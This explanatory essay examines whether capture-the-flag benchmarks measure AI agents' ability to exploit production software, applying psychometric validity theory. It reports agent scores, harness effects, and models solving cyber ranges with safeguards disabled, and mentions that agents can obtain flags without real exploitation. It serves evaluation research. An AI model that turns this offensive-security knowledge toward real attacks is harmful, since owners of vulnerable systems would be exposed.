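# Capture-the-flag exploit tasks as a measure of real-world exploitation ability

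## What capture-the-flag challenges are and what is inferred from them

A capture-the-flag (CTF) challenge is a computer security exercise in which a solver must break a program or service to obtain a secret string, the flag. Submitting the correct string counts as solving the challenge. People have competed at these exercises since the 1990s, teachers build courses around them, and employers use them to spot talent. Since 2023 researchers have also used them to test AI systems, and AI developers and government institutes now cite the scores when they judge how much a model could help an attacker. Those judgements concern production software, which people run for real purposes, while the challenges are mostly small programs written to be broken.

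### Flaws, exploits and flags

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner forbids. For example, if a vending machine's refund button keeps working for a second after the can has dropped, a customer can get a free drink. The exploit is the sequence of button presses that takes advantage of the flaw. In software, an exploit is an input or a piece of code, and it more often gives someone access to protected data or control of a computer.

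A known flaw is one that the software's manufacturer has learned of and announced. Known flaws usually have a number in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), and they remain dangerous wherever the patch hasn't been installed. A zero-day is a flaw that the manufacturer hasn't yet learned of, so called because the manufacturer has had no days to fix it.

A capture-the-flag challenge tests whether participants can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. Its designer puts a vulnerability in a program, hides a secret string called the flag where normal use can't reach it, and gives a point to anyone who submits the string. Marking is easy because the designer has only a string to check, but a participant who gets the flag without exploiting the vulnerability also gets the point. The program also has a vulnerability because the designer put one there, which nobody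 can assume of real-world software.

### The competitions

The contests began at DEF CON, an American hacker convention. Most accounts date the first one to 1996, but *NYU CTF Bench* (Shao, Jancheska and colleagues, 2024) gives 1993, the year of the first convention. Two formats have become standard. In a Jeopardy contest, named after the television quiz, the organisers post separate puzzles worth different numbers of points, and teams collect as many points as they can. In an attack-and-defence contest, each team defends its own live services while attacking those of the other teams, so it faces opponents who repair their services and attack back. The AI benchmarks described below all use the Jeopardy format.

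Jeopardy puzzles fall into about six categories, and only two of them consist of exploiting software. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", solvers abuse a flaw in a compiled program, often an error in how it handles memory, to gain access they shouldn't have. In web challenges, they do the same to a website and the server behind it.

The other categories mostly test skills other than exploitation. In forensics, the solver recovers hidden data from damaged files, disk images or recordings of network traffic, without attacking a program. Reverse engineering means working out what a compiled program does without its source code. That is often enough to reveal the flag, though Shao and colleagues note that some of these challenges also require an exploit. Cryptography challenges involve breaking weak or misused encryption, either in a file or on a server that the solver has to query.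 A miscellaneous category covers the rest, from data analysis to mobile apps, and contests for beginners add "general skills" such as using a command line.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) describes a challenge from HKCert, a Hong Kong contest, in which the solver faces a login page that requires a name, a password and one-time codes. The organisers supply a copy of the site's source code with a dummy flag in it and keep the real flag on a running server. The supplied files contain the login details, and the page doesn't check the one-time codes properly. A solver who exploits both flaws can log in and read the real flag.

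### How a language model comes to play

A language model on its own only produces text. To attempt a challenge it has to run commands and see what happens, so researchers turn it into an LLM agent: a model run in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The software around the model, which supplies the tools, the instructions and the budget, is the harness. Zhang and colleagues write their loop as three operations repeated at each step *t*:

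- Act: (r_t, a_t) = Act(m_t). The model reads its memory m_t and writes a response r_t, which contains an action a_t, normally one command.
- Execute: (s_t, o_t) = Execute(s_{t−1}, a_t). The harness runs the command on the environment, which moves from state s_{t−1} to s_t and returns an output o_t.
- Update: m_{t+1} = Update(m_t, r_t, o_t). The harness adds the response and the output to the memory for the next step.

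The loop stops when the agent submits an answer or runs out of steps. In the main Cybench runs, the agent had 15 steps, and its memory held only the opening instructions and the last three exchanges.

A trace is the full record of what an agent did and observed during one attempt. In *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?*, Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues (2026) save every command, terminal output and tool call, and use this record to give partial credit for milestones such as recovering a password. Most benchmarks base the score only on whether the flag was correct.

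The harness can matter as much as the model. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents*, Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues (2024) first gave OpenAI's GPT-4o ten actions and one attempt per task, and it solved 26 of 85. They then allowed thirty turns and five attempts, installed more tools, and had the model make a plan and write down its reasoning before each command. Without retraining, GPT-4o then solved 79. When a stronger model, o1-preview, did only the planning, the total rose to 81. A score of 30% or 93% for GPT-4o on these tasks is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the harness and the number of attempts.

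### From contest to benchmark

InterCode-CTF, the first of the widely used agent benchmarks, grew out of *InterCode* (Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2023), which introduced a sandbox where models could write code, run it and correct it. The paper suggested CTF puzzles as a natural extension, since solving one takes several steps and more than one programming language. A later workshop paper by Yang, Prabhakar and colleagues, *Language Agents as Hackers*, presented the full set of 100 tasks, taken from picoCTF, a contest for high-school students. Two of the researchers assembled the set in six hours, and they needed 3.5 minutes on average to solve a task. GPT-4, given ten turns per task, solved 40, all within its first few turns. When its first idea failed, it tended to repeat the same commands with small changes.

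NYU CTF Bench uses university-level challenges from CSAW, New York University's annual security event. Shao and colleagues started with 568 challenges and kept the 200 they could confirm still worked. They gave each of five models five tries at every challenge. GPT-4 did best, solving ten of the 200, a count calculated from its success rates by category. Two open-weight models, Mixtral and LLaMA, solved none.

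Cybench is smaller and harder, with 40 challenges from four professional-level competitions held between 2022 and 2024. Its most useful addition was to measure difficulty by how long the first human team took to solve each challenge in the original contest, which does not depend on the puzzle writer's opinion. These times range from 2 minutes to 24 hours and 54 minutes. In single attempts without hints, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved seven challenges (17.5%), the best result among eight models. No model in those runs solved a challenge that had taken the fastest human team longer than 11 minutes.

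A benchmark's content matters here as much as its difficulty. The table breaks down the first two collections by category and gives InterCode-CTF results from 2023 and from December 2024, when Turtayev and colleagues declared that benchmark saturated. They had dropped 15 tasks, most of which depended on internet resources that were no longer available.

| Category | InterCode-CTF tasks | GPT-4 solved, 2023 | Turtayev and colleagues solved, 2024 | NYU CTF Bench tasks |
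|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary exploitation | 4 | 0 | 1 of 1 | 39 |
| Web | 2 | 2 | 2 of 2 | 19 |
| Reverse engineering | 27 | 7 | 25 of 26 | 51 |
| Cryptography | 19 | 4 | 14 of 15 | 52 |
| Forensics | 15 | 7 | 10 of 12 | 15 |
| General skills | 33 | 20 | 29 of 29 | none |
| Miscellaneous | none | none | none | 24 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 81 of 85 | 200 |

Binary exploitation and web challenges make up 6% of InterCode-CTF and 29% of NYU CTF Bench. The 2024 score of 95% on InterCode-CTF came from 81 captured flags, only three of which were in those two categories. An agent that failed all three would still have scored 92%. The result is good evidence that agents can solve beginners' puzzles, but it provides almost no information about their ability to exploit software.

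### Where scores stand in late 2026

The early scores are now out of date. In the spring of 2026, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4% and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview 68.6% on the hardest set of CTF tasks at the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, Digital Today reported. GPT-5.5 finished one reverse-engineering task in under 11 minutes, while AISI put the time for a human expert at about 12 hours. By September, the next generation of models had reached the maximum score on some tests. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on a set of self-contained vulnerability research and exploitation challenges, up from 85% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported a score of 100% on ExploitBench.

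The older benchmarks are still in use, but comparing their percentages across years can mislead. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and reports that the median model recovered 79% of the flags on InterCode-CTF and 36% on Cybench. The InterCode-CTF figure is below the 95% reported in 2024 because the test conditions were stricter, not because models had got worse. Milner and colleagues allowed roughly one attempt per challenge and counted it as failed once it had cost three dollars. The 2024 team allowed five attempts and tuned its harness to the benchmark, but neither figure is an upper limit on what an agent can do.

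Evaluators have moved on to cyber ranges, simulated networks of several machines on which an agent can attempt a whole attack. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models, with their safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run on the institute's most difficult range. The designers of that range had not deliberately built in a way to break into the network. Such a test is much closer to a real attack than a capture-the-flag challenge is.

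### Three readings of one sentence

Suppose a developer announces that its agent solved 80% of the challenges in a 40-task benchmark. At minimum, this means the agent submitted 32 correct flags with a particular harness and budget. It doesn't establish that the agent exploited a vulnerability in all 32 challenges, because an agent can sometimes get a flag without exploiting anything.

People usually take the score as a forecast that the agent would solve about four in five other challenges of the same kind, such as those in next year's contest. Turtayev and colleagues generalized in this way when they concluded from 85 tasks that language models had passed the high-school level in offensive security, since that level covers all the tasks that a contest for that age group might set. The label is also uncertain. *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF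 Tasks* (2026) uses the same InterCode-CTF collection but places its hardest tasks at the level employers expect of junior security professionals.

The most ambitious reading of capture-the-flag (CTF) results is that the agent could break into production software. Zhang and colleagues come close to it. They grant that a typical challenge exercises one skill in isolation while real attacks may chain several flaws together, but maintain that "carefully chosen CTFs can serve as effective proxies for real-world hacking." Al-Kaswan and colleagues also treat the challenges as a proxy for practical competence. Safety policies need this reading too, because their thresholds concern real-world ability. OpenAI places a model at its "Critical" level if, among other criteria, it can find and build working zero-day exploits in many hardened real-world systems without human help. Solving CTF challenges,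 however many, does not directly meet that definition, so a further argument is needed to connect the results to real-world ability.

People also draw conclusions from low scores, which can be falsely reassuring. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) tested a code-writing model and three peers on Cybench, counting a challenge as solved if any of ten attempts succeeded. All four models solved between 17% and 27% of the challenges, and the report presented this as a sign of the limits of frontier models. But the peers included Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b, older open-weight models well short of the frontier, so the scores supported little beyond a claim about those four models under that harness.

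An agent that solved its 32 tasks may do badly on next year's, for instance because its training data included solutions to the old ones. It may also do well in every new contest but fail to exploit a large mail server in which nobody has planted a flaw for it to find. An agent with a mediocre score might still be dangerous to neglected systems that are easier to break into than a hard challenge. Generalizing from these tasks to other challenges and generalizing from challenges to production software are separate inferences, and each can fail even if the one before it holds. Psychologists who design tests for people have studied such inferences for most of a century, under the name "validity".

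## What psychometric theory requires before a score can be trusted

In psychometrics, "validity" is how well evidence and theory support the conclusions people draw from a test score. A test can support some conclusions and not others. A spelling test may show which children can spell the words on a list, but it is weak evidence about who will write well. Validity theory comes from work on tests of intelligence, personality and school achievement, and researchers have recently begun to apply it to AI benchmarks.

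### When no single outcome can settle the question

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, described four ways to validate a test:

- **Predictive validation:** the investigator gives the test, later measures the outcome it should forecast (the criterion), and computes the correlation between the two.
- **Concurrent validation:** the procedure is the same, but the test and the criterion come at about the same time. It suits a tester who wants to replace one measure with a cheaper one, such as dictation with a multiple-choice spelling test.
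- **Content validation:** the tester defines the whole range of tasks that matter and samples from it systematically.
- **Construct validation:** the tester gathers many kinds of evidence that the score reflects an attribute, or construct, which no single outcome or set of tasks defines.

Predictive validation would be the obvious choice for a CTF score, but it needs an accepted measure of exploitation ability, and the candidates all fall short. Success at exploiting known flaws doesn't measure the ability to find them. Bug bounty income depends partly on which companies a hacker chooses to target. Zero-day discoveries come closest, but nobody knows how many zero-days a given program contains, so a tester can't tell whether an agent that found none missed them or had none to find. Content validation has a similar problem because it needs an agreed definition of all the exploitation tasks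 in production software.

Cronbach and Meehl reserved construct validation for cases where no criterion or body of tasks is "entirely adequate to define the quality to be measured." They also warned that a criterion may be no better than the test. In their example, a psychologist checks a drawing test for "compulsive rigidity" against a psychiatrist's ratings. One patient shows no rigidity on the test, but the psychiatrist rates him as rigid, partly because he leaned over to straighten a desk blotter. Straightening blotters is about as good a sample of rigidity as the drawing test, so the disagreement doesn't show whether the test or the rating is wrong.

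Their alternative to a single criterion was the nomological network, a connected set of stated laws that includes the construct. The laws relate observations to each other, the construct to observations, and the construct to other constructs. The laws can be statistical and the network can be sketchy, but some of it has to yield predictions that observation could contradict.

They illustrated this with an imaginary test of proneness to anxiety, whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat when someone tells them they have failed an exam. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) That correlation alone would also fit a test of academic ambition. But the scores also correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness, .68 with an established anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or career aims, a pattern that anxiety would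 produce but ambition would not.

Evidence for a construct can come from differences between groups, correlations with other tests, and the test's internal structure. For example, churchgoers should score higher than non-churchgoers on a scale of attitudes to the church. Cronbach and Meehl expected only a rough match between scores and groups, since a scale that separated the groups perfectly would be measuring attendance rather than attitude. High agreement among a test's items supports the interpretation only if the theory implies that the items should agree.

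Changes in scores are also informative, especially after an intervention, because coaching that raises scores should also raise the ability itself. Finally, the investigator can watch people take the test. One study did this with a US Navy aptitude test and found that it drew on two separate abilities, spatial visualisation and mathematical reasoning. Traces make this kind of study unusually easy to do on LLM agents.

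### How much of a score belongs to the construct

Cronbach and Meehl wanted to know how much of the variance in a test's scores (the spread between test-takers) comes from the construct, rather than whether the test is simply valid or invalid. The evidence usually gives only upper and lower bounds on that share, as in their example of a creativity test.

Suppose creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. The square of the correlation is the share of variance the two tests have in common, here .40² = .16. So at least 16% of the creativity test's reliable variance is unrelated to creativity.

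For the lower bound, they compared the test with a laboratory task, Maier's "hatrack" problem, in which people have to improvise a hat rack from a few parts. Let c be the correlation between the test and creativity, and h the correlation between the task and creativity. If creativity is the only thing that the test and the task share, their correlation equals c × h. They found it reasonable to imagine a correlation of .60, and since h can't exceed 1, c must be at least .60. Creativity then accounts for at least .60² = .36 of the test's variance. Combining the two bounds gives

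.36 ≤ c² ≤ .84.

The lower bound is tentative because the test and the task might also share something irrelevant, such as patience with puzzles. Part of the .60 would then come from patience, and creativity's share could be below 36%. Even with two respectable correlations, the range is so wide that the test could be mediocre or good.

The calculation is harder to apply to language models because its upper bound depends on a skill that is independent of the construct, and newer, larger models tend to improve at nearly everything together. A correlation between CTF and arithmetic scores across models wouldn't show that part of the CTF score was irrelevant to exploitation ability, since models that are better at exploitation may also be better at arithmetic. To separate the two, a researcher would need models of similar general ability that differ in their ability to exploit software.

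### Agreement between different methods

Two tests can also agree because they use the same method. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) proposed measuring at least two traits, each by at least two methods, and comparing all the correlations. Evidence is convergent when different methods of measuring one trait agree, and discriminant when measures of different traits don't agree closely, even if they share a method.

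One of their examples comes from a 1937 study that measured hunger and thirst in laboratory animals, each with an obstruction box and an activity wheel. In the box, an animal has to cross a barrier to reach a reward, and the wheel records how much it runs. The figures in brackets are reliabilities, or how closely a measure's results agree when it is repeated.

| | Hunger, box | Thirst, box | Hunger, wheel | Thirst, wheel |
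|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger, box | (.58) | | | |
| Thirst, box | .54 | (not reported) | | |
| Hunger, wheel | .48 | .31 | (.83) | |
| Thirst, wheel | .35 | .33 | .87 | (.92) |

The two measures of hunger correlate .48 and the two measures of thirst .33, so there is some convergence. Campbell and Fiske then required each of these figures to exceed the correlations between measures that share neither trait nor method, which are .31 and .35. Hunger passes and thirst does not. They also wanted two measures of one trait to agree more closely than measures of different traits made by the same method. Both traits fail that test. Hunger and thirst correlate .54 in the box and .87 on the wheel, where the figure is about as high as the wheel's own reliabilities. The wheel seems to measure mostly how much an animal likes to run. (A fourth requirement, that the traits show the same pattern of relationships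 under every method, needs at least three traits to be informative.)

AI benchmarks have a similar problem. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and dropped eight whose scores were saturated or distorted by answer formatting. A reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark ranked the models about as similarly as two reasoning benchmarks did, so the labels did not mark separable abilities. In an analysis of reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared score format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138). When the researchers classified score formats only by whether a language model did the grading, the effect of a shared concept disappeared.

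A benchmark's results can even resemble those of tests for something else. Accuracy on BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning benchmarks than with scores on other bias benchmarks. One BBQ question says that John and Maria often go to the gym and asks which of them is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell, and a model may get this wrong because of prejudice or poor reasoning.

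Desai and colleagues included only tasks that a model completes in a single reply, so they did not test CTF agents. They also did not remove the effect of general ability, which probably explains some of the overlap between reasoning and knowledge. Their findings are still a reason to interpret agreement between CTF benchmarks cautiously, because InterCode-CTF, NYU CTF Bench and Cybench all use contest puzzles and score by a string match. Campbell and Fiske treated agreement between very similar methods as evidence of reliability, and only agreement between very different methods as evidence of validity. If an agent does well on all three benchmarks, its score is probably reproducible, but a comparison with attempts on production software would be better evidence of validity.

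### Tests that are too narrow or too broad

Samuel Messick, a psychologist at the Educational Testing Service, brought these ideas into one framework. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), he argued that validity is a property of a score's interpretation rather than of the test, and described six aspects of it. He was writing about assessing people, but each aspect also raises a question about CTF scores.

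| Aspect | What the tester needs to show | Question for a CTF score |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks are relevant to the construct and represent all its important parts | Do the challenges cover the flaws and programs that attackers meet? |
| Substantive | Test-takers really use the processes that the theory assumes | Do traces show agents finding and exploiting the flaw? |
| Structural | The scoring fits the structure of the construct | Should a forensics flag count as much as one from binary exploitation? |
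| Generalizability | The meaning of scores holds across tasks, settings and groups | Does the score survive new challenges or a different harness? |
| External | Scores correlate with other measures as the theory predicts | Does the score follow success against production software? |
| Consequential | The effects of using the scores, intended or not, are acceptable | What happens if a safety team relies on a score that is too low? |

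A total score raises a problem with the structural aspect of validity because it lets strong performance in one area make up for failure in another. Messick criticised this in a test used to place students in mathematics courses. InterCode-CTF has the same weakness, since flags from its many non-exploitation tasks can hide a complete failure at exploitation.

Messick named two main threats to validity. Construct underrepresentation means the test is too narrow and leaves out important parts of the construct. For example, a set of challenges that always includes short, readable source code would not test the ability to find a flaw in a large codebase. Construct-irrelevant variance means the test is too broad, so scores also vary for reasons unrelated to the construct. He thought every assessment suffers from both to some degree.

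Irrelevant variance can push scores in either direction. Construct-irrelevant difficulty makes them too low, as when complicated language in a history exam causes poor readers to fail questions they could have answered. A harness can lower an agent's score in the same way, as it did for GPT-4o in the first runs by Turtayev and colleagues. Construct-irrelevant easiness makes scores too high, as when a reader already knows the passage in a comprehension test. Contamination does this to benchmark scores when the model has encountered a challenge or its solution before the test, perhaps in its training data.

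Whether a skill required by a test is irrelevant depends on the construct being measured. Messick noted that difficult text isn't a flaw in a test if the job it should predict also requires reading. Similarly, a CTF challenge that requires command-line skill doesn't penalise anyone unfairly, because attacks on production software usually require it too. Requiring participants to guess what the puzzle writer had in mind is harder to defend.

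Making a test more realistic does not remove the threat. Messick quoted the educationalist Grant Wiggins's observation that "the complexity of context is made manageable by contextual clues." A trainee doctor examining an actor who plays a patient knows that the actor has been assigned an illness and that the symptoms will fit it. A CTF challenge may look like an ordinary company website, but the solver knows that it contains an exploitable flaw, and often knows the flaw's category. Real attackers also use clues, such as version numbers and error messages, so the tester has to ask whether a solver relied on clues that production software would also provide. The same applies to cyber ranges, although those without a planted way in, such as AISI's hardest, provide fewer clues.

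### Four inferences from a flag to a decision

Messick's framework is broad but gives little guidance on where to begin. Michael Kane's approach is more practical. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, Kane (2013) asks testers to write out their reasoning as a chain of inferences from the performance to the decision, and then to check the assumptions behind each. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments*, a guide to the method, describes four inferences: from an observation to a score, from the score to performance in the test setting generally, from there to performance in the real world, and finally to an action.

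The agent from the previous section solved 32 of 40 challenges. Suppose its developer concludes from this that the model needs stronger safeguards before release. The argument for that conclusion is as follows.

**Scoring.** The agent submitted correct flags for 32 of the 40 challenges. Counting these as 32 successful exploits and eight failures assumes that an agent can't get a flag without an exploit, and that nothing in the harness stopped it from solving the other eight. Such assumptions can be badly wrong. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study of ten agent benchmarks in which an agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline-booking tasks.

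Generalization is the inference that an agent that solved 80% of these 40 challenges would solve about 80% of similar ones. It assumes that the 40 are a fair sample and that the agent hadn't seen them before. Even with a random sample of 40, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 65% to 90%.

**Extrapolation** is the inference that an agent that can solve most challenges of this kind can also exploit production software. Kane separates it from generalization because it concerns a wider set of tasks. *Reflections on a framework for validation five years on* (2015) explains the difference with school examinations, where generalization covers every question the syllabus would have allowed and extrapolation goes beyond the syllabus. New CTF challenges cannot establish extrapolation, however many are added, because they all belong to the narrower set.

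**Decision.** The agent can exploit production software, so the developer should strengthen its safeguards. This inference assumes that the ability is dangerous enough to justify stronger safeguards and that they would help. It also depends on whether holding back a harmless model would be worse than releasing a dangerous one.

The conclusion needs all four inferences, so strong evidence for one can't make up for the failure of another. Caban gives a rule of thumb for how losses compound, treating them as independent. If an evaluation keeps 70% of the valid signal when its tasks are written, 80% when it simulates users and 75% when it grades the results, it keeps 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 42% overall. This rule fits CTF scores only loosely because their errors can also offset each other. A contaminated benchmark raises a score and a poor harness lowers it, so the score may look reasonable while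 both assumptions are false.

The guide to Kane's method recommends starting with the most questionable assumption. For CTF scores, that is probably extrapolation, the assumption that performance on CTF tasks reflects real-world exploitation ability, because it is the largest inferential step and developers can't test it by improving the benchmark.

### Disputes over what validity is

Some theorists think this approach avoids the main question. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, hold that a test is valid for an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. On this view, correlations and networks may help investigators find out whether a test is valid, but they do not make it valid.

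The causal definition handles some CTF cases well. Suppose two agents are equally good at exploiting software, but one has trained on published solutions and scores 30 points higher. Exploitation ability did not cause the gap, so the benchmark failed to measure that ability in this comparison. This is true even if scores and ability correlate well across a hundred other agents.

For language models, however, the requirement that the attribute exist is hard to meet. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, points out that it's unclear what it would mean for a model to possess reasoning rather than behave in ways that resemble it. Researchers who study models' internal workings have mostly found mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. A defender of the causal view could say the ability is the behaviour itself,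 but Freiesleben replies that one kind of behaviour doesn't cause another, so the theory would lose the causal claim that distinguishes it.

Freiesleben also criticises the approach of Messick and Kane, which he calls inferential. It asks whether evidence supports the conclusions drawn from a score, and in his view it gives researchers too little help in working out what the construct is. He prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network because it gives a construct meaning through its relationships and makes no claim about what exists inside a model. He proposes four steps:

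1. State the network, including the tasks that make up the capability and its relationships to other capabilities.
2. Build a benchmark for each task and validate it.
3. Combine the task scores and check whether they correlate with other capabilities as the network predicts.
4. Where theory and data conflict, revise the benchmark or the network.

Networks are also easier to test on models than on people, since a researcher can run one model on dozens of benchmarks without fatigue affecting the scores. Deciding what the network should contain is harder. For reasoning, Freiesleben starts from an established theory of human cognitive abilities, although he accepts that abilities in language models may be related to one another differently. There is no comparable theory of exploitation ability.

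Freiesleben's case is strongest for abstract constructs such as reasoning or morality. Exploitation is more concrete, because anyone with access to the system can check whether an exploit worked. Kane distinguished observable attributes from theoretical constructs and, as Freiesleben acknowledges, thought the latter usually do need a network. Exploitation ability lies somewhere in between. Each success is observable, but the claim that one ability explains success with browsers, mail servers and industrial equipment is a theory. Kane's chain and Cronbach and Meehl's network therefore work well together, because the chain identifies the assumptions in the argument and the network supplies predictions that can test them.

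Theorists also disagree about whether the consequences of testing are part of validity. Messick included them because, he argued, value judgements already influence what people measure and how they interpret it. Cizek, in *Validating test score meaning and defending test score use*, objects that this combines two incompatible questions, whether evidence supports the meaning of a score and whether anyone should use it for a given purpose. The American professional standards for testing take a middle position. According to Shepard (2016), in *Evaluating test validity*, they define validity as support for interpretations of scores "for proposed uses of tests."

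Messick thought bad consequences count against a test's validity only when they result from underrepresentation or irrelevant variance, a narrower position than some of his critics suggest. If an accurate CTF score leads a company to delay a useful product, any harm from the delay is a matter for policy. But if a model scores low because its harness lacked a basic tool, and the company then releases the model without safeguards, any resulting harm is partly due to the test. Cizek would call the release a failure of use and Messick would call it a failure of validity, but both would want the company to examine the harness and the release decision.

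### What benchmark builders report

Few makers of AI benchmarks provide this kind of evidence. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading AI conferences. They started with 46,114 articles, narrowed them down using keywords and a language model, and had 29 experts make the final selection and record how each benchmark worked.

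About 78% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, so roughly 59% of the benchmarks had either a disputed definition or none. Only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to, and the reviewers accepted fairly modest evidence, such as an argument that the tasks came from real work. Just 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

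The review stops in 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences, which may include many security evaluations. When two experts independently coded a sample of 46 papers, their agreement was moderate (.52, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). The review also counts what articles reported, and a benchmark may work well even if its makers never justified it. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, go further than this evidence allows when they conclude that the lack of validity evidence makes many benchmarks "largely useless".

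The CTF benchmarks share some of the habits that Bean and colleagues criticise. Their developers took challenges from contests written for people and chose them partly because they were available and still worked. Bean and colleagues illustrate the risk with mathematics exams that forbid calculators. These exams use numbers that are easy to work with, so good results would not predict how well a model handles awkward ones. Contest organisers likewise choose problems that a team can finish before the contest ends. Cybench's use of human solving times, however, is a good example of the comparison with people that only 32.4% of the reviewed articles included.

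### Predictions that could fail

Exploitation ability is how reliably a person or agent, given unfamiliar production software and a fixed budget, finds a flaw and produces an exploit that does something the owner forbids. If CTF scores measure this ability, at least five predictions should hold. Together with the definition, these predictions form a small nomological network.

1. **Repairing the flaw stops the flags.** If someone fixes the planted flaw and changes nothing else, solvers should no longer capture the flag, unless they find another flaw to exploit. Flags that keep coming without any exploit would refute the scoring inference.
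2. **Scores hold on new challenges.** Agents should do about as well on freshly written challenges of equal difficulty. A sharp drop would suggest that they had remembered solutions to the old ones.
3. **Practitioners score higher.** People who exploit production software for a living should, on average, outscore programmers of similar experience who don't. If there were no difference, the challenges would probably be testing general programming skill or practice with puzzles.
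4. **Scores predict success on production software.** Solvers with higher scores should exploit more flaws in it, both known and new, under the same budget. A correlation near zero would refute the extrapolation.
5. **The relevant categories predict best.** Scores in binary exploitation and web challenges should predict that success better than scores in forensics, cryptography or general programming. If a general programming benchmark predicted it equally well, CTF scores would add little to what developers already know about a model.

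The predictions are most useful together because they test different rival explanations of a high score. An agent that relies on memory should fail the second prediction. One that is good only at contest puzzles could pass the first two but fail the fourth. If general ability explains the scores, the first four could all hold, and only the fifth would reveal it.

A failed prediction doesn't always show what went wrong. Cronbach and Meehl listed three possibilities: the test doesn't measure the construct, the network is mistaken, or the experiment was a poor test of the prediction. Suppose an agent with high CTF scores fails to exploit a mail server. The scores may have been misleading, finding flaws and exploiting them may be separate abilities, or the harness may have been unable to run the server properly. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmark first, because methods for validating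 benchmarks are still immature.

Cronbach and Meehl allowed researchers to revise the network after a failure, for instance by splitting exploitation ability in two, as long as they tested the new version on fresh data. They were stricter with people who use tests to make decisions. Until the predictions have held up, these people can use a score to choose what to investigate next, but not to justify a final decision.

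## How challenge programs differ from production software

A tester checking what Messick called the content aspect of validity needs to know what people do when they attack production software and how much of that work a challenge includes. Any general comparison has exceptions, because challenges range from toy puzzles to what Zhang and colleagues describe as highly accurate simulations of professional hacking.

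### How professionals look for flaws

Professionals do much of their work before they have a flaw to exploit. The security researcher Daniel Votipka and colleagues studied testers, who examine software before its release, and hackers, who examine it afterwards, and described a process that both groups follow. *The Industrial Age of Hacking* adds a step in which people deliberately choose which software to examine. CTF solvers skip that step because the organisers give them the program. Professionals may also have to work out what a compiled program does, a skill that reverse engineering challenges do test. In *A Human-Centric Approach to Software Vulnerability Discovery*, Votipka calls this work an essential and time-consuming part of finding flaws.

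In *Understanding Hackers' Work* (2023), an interview study, practitioners often described relying on intuition to find flaws. They have a mental model of how the software should behave and look for operations that make it do something else. On a shopping site, for example, a tester might change the customer number in a request and see whether the site returns someone else's invoice. Finding one flaw draws their attention to that part of the software, where they often find more.

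These practitioners attributed their intuition to experience, including CTF events, earlier tests, previous work for the same client or industry, and years spent as developers. Some professionals therefore believe that CTF practice helped them, although the interviews don't measure how much. Knowledge of a client's systems is useful in real work but not in a challenge written from scratch.

### What the challenges cover

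*Cybersecurity Knowledge and Skills Taught in Capture the Flag Challenges* (2021) analysed the topics of 15,963 solutions that players published after contests, by matching keywords in the text to security curricula. Cryptography was the most common curriculum unit. Data security, the wider area that includes cryptography, made up 27.6% of the topics, while software security made up only 10%.

Those shares are rough, since only 54% of the solutions contained any of the keywords. Players also use slang such as "pwn" that may not appear in a curriculum, so the count could understate software exploitation. Even so, an overall score from a typical mixture of challenges, such as the one in NYU CTF Bench, mostly reflects skills other than software exploitation.

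*Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (2025) takes the more favourable view that well-designed challenges cover most real-world security scenarios. This is plausible if it means that they cover the same topics, but exploiting a memory error in a 200-line puzzle can be very different work from exploiting one in a web browser, even though both belong to the same topic.

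In *HackEd*, Votipka, Zhang and Mazurek worked through 313 challenges from 31 popular online exercises and found programs on the scale of real software in only nine exercises. They may have missed a few because they sampled mainly easier challenges, but organisers of 15 exercises responded to the findings and generally agreed that realistic programs were rare. The review left out contests whose aim is to find the best hackers, so it is better evidence about teaching exercises than about expert competitions.

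### The differences, feature by feature

The table sorts the differences by Messick's threats to validity: underrepresentation, irrelevant easiness and irrelevant difficulty. Some features fit more than one description.

| Feature | Typical challenge | Production software | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size and age of the code | Short and written for the contest | Often large, with years of changes by many people | Underrepresentation |
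| Certainty that a flaw exists | The organisers guarantee one | Nobody knows in advance | Irrelevant easiness |
| Number of flaws | Usually one intended route | Unknown, sometimes many | Irrelevant difficulty |
| Hints | Title, category, points and sometimes direct advice | Version numbers, error messages, old bug reports | Irrelevant easiness, or difficulty if they mislead |
| Protective measures | The puzzle writer chooses which to leave on | Often on, but neglected systems vary | Underrepresentation |
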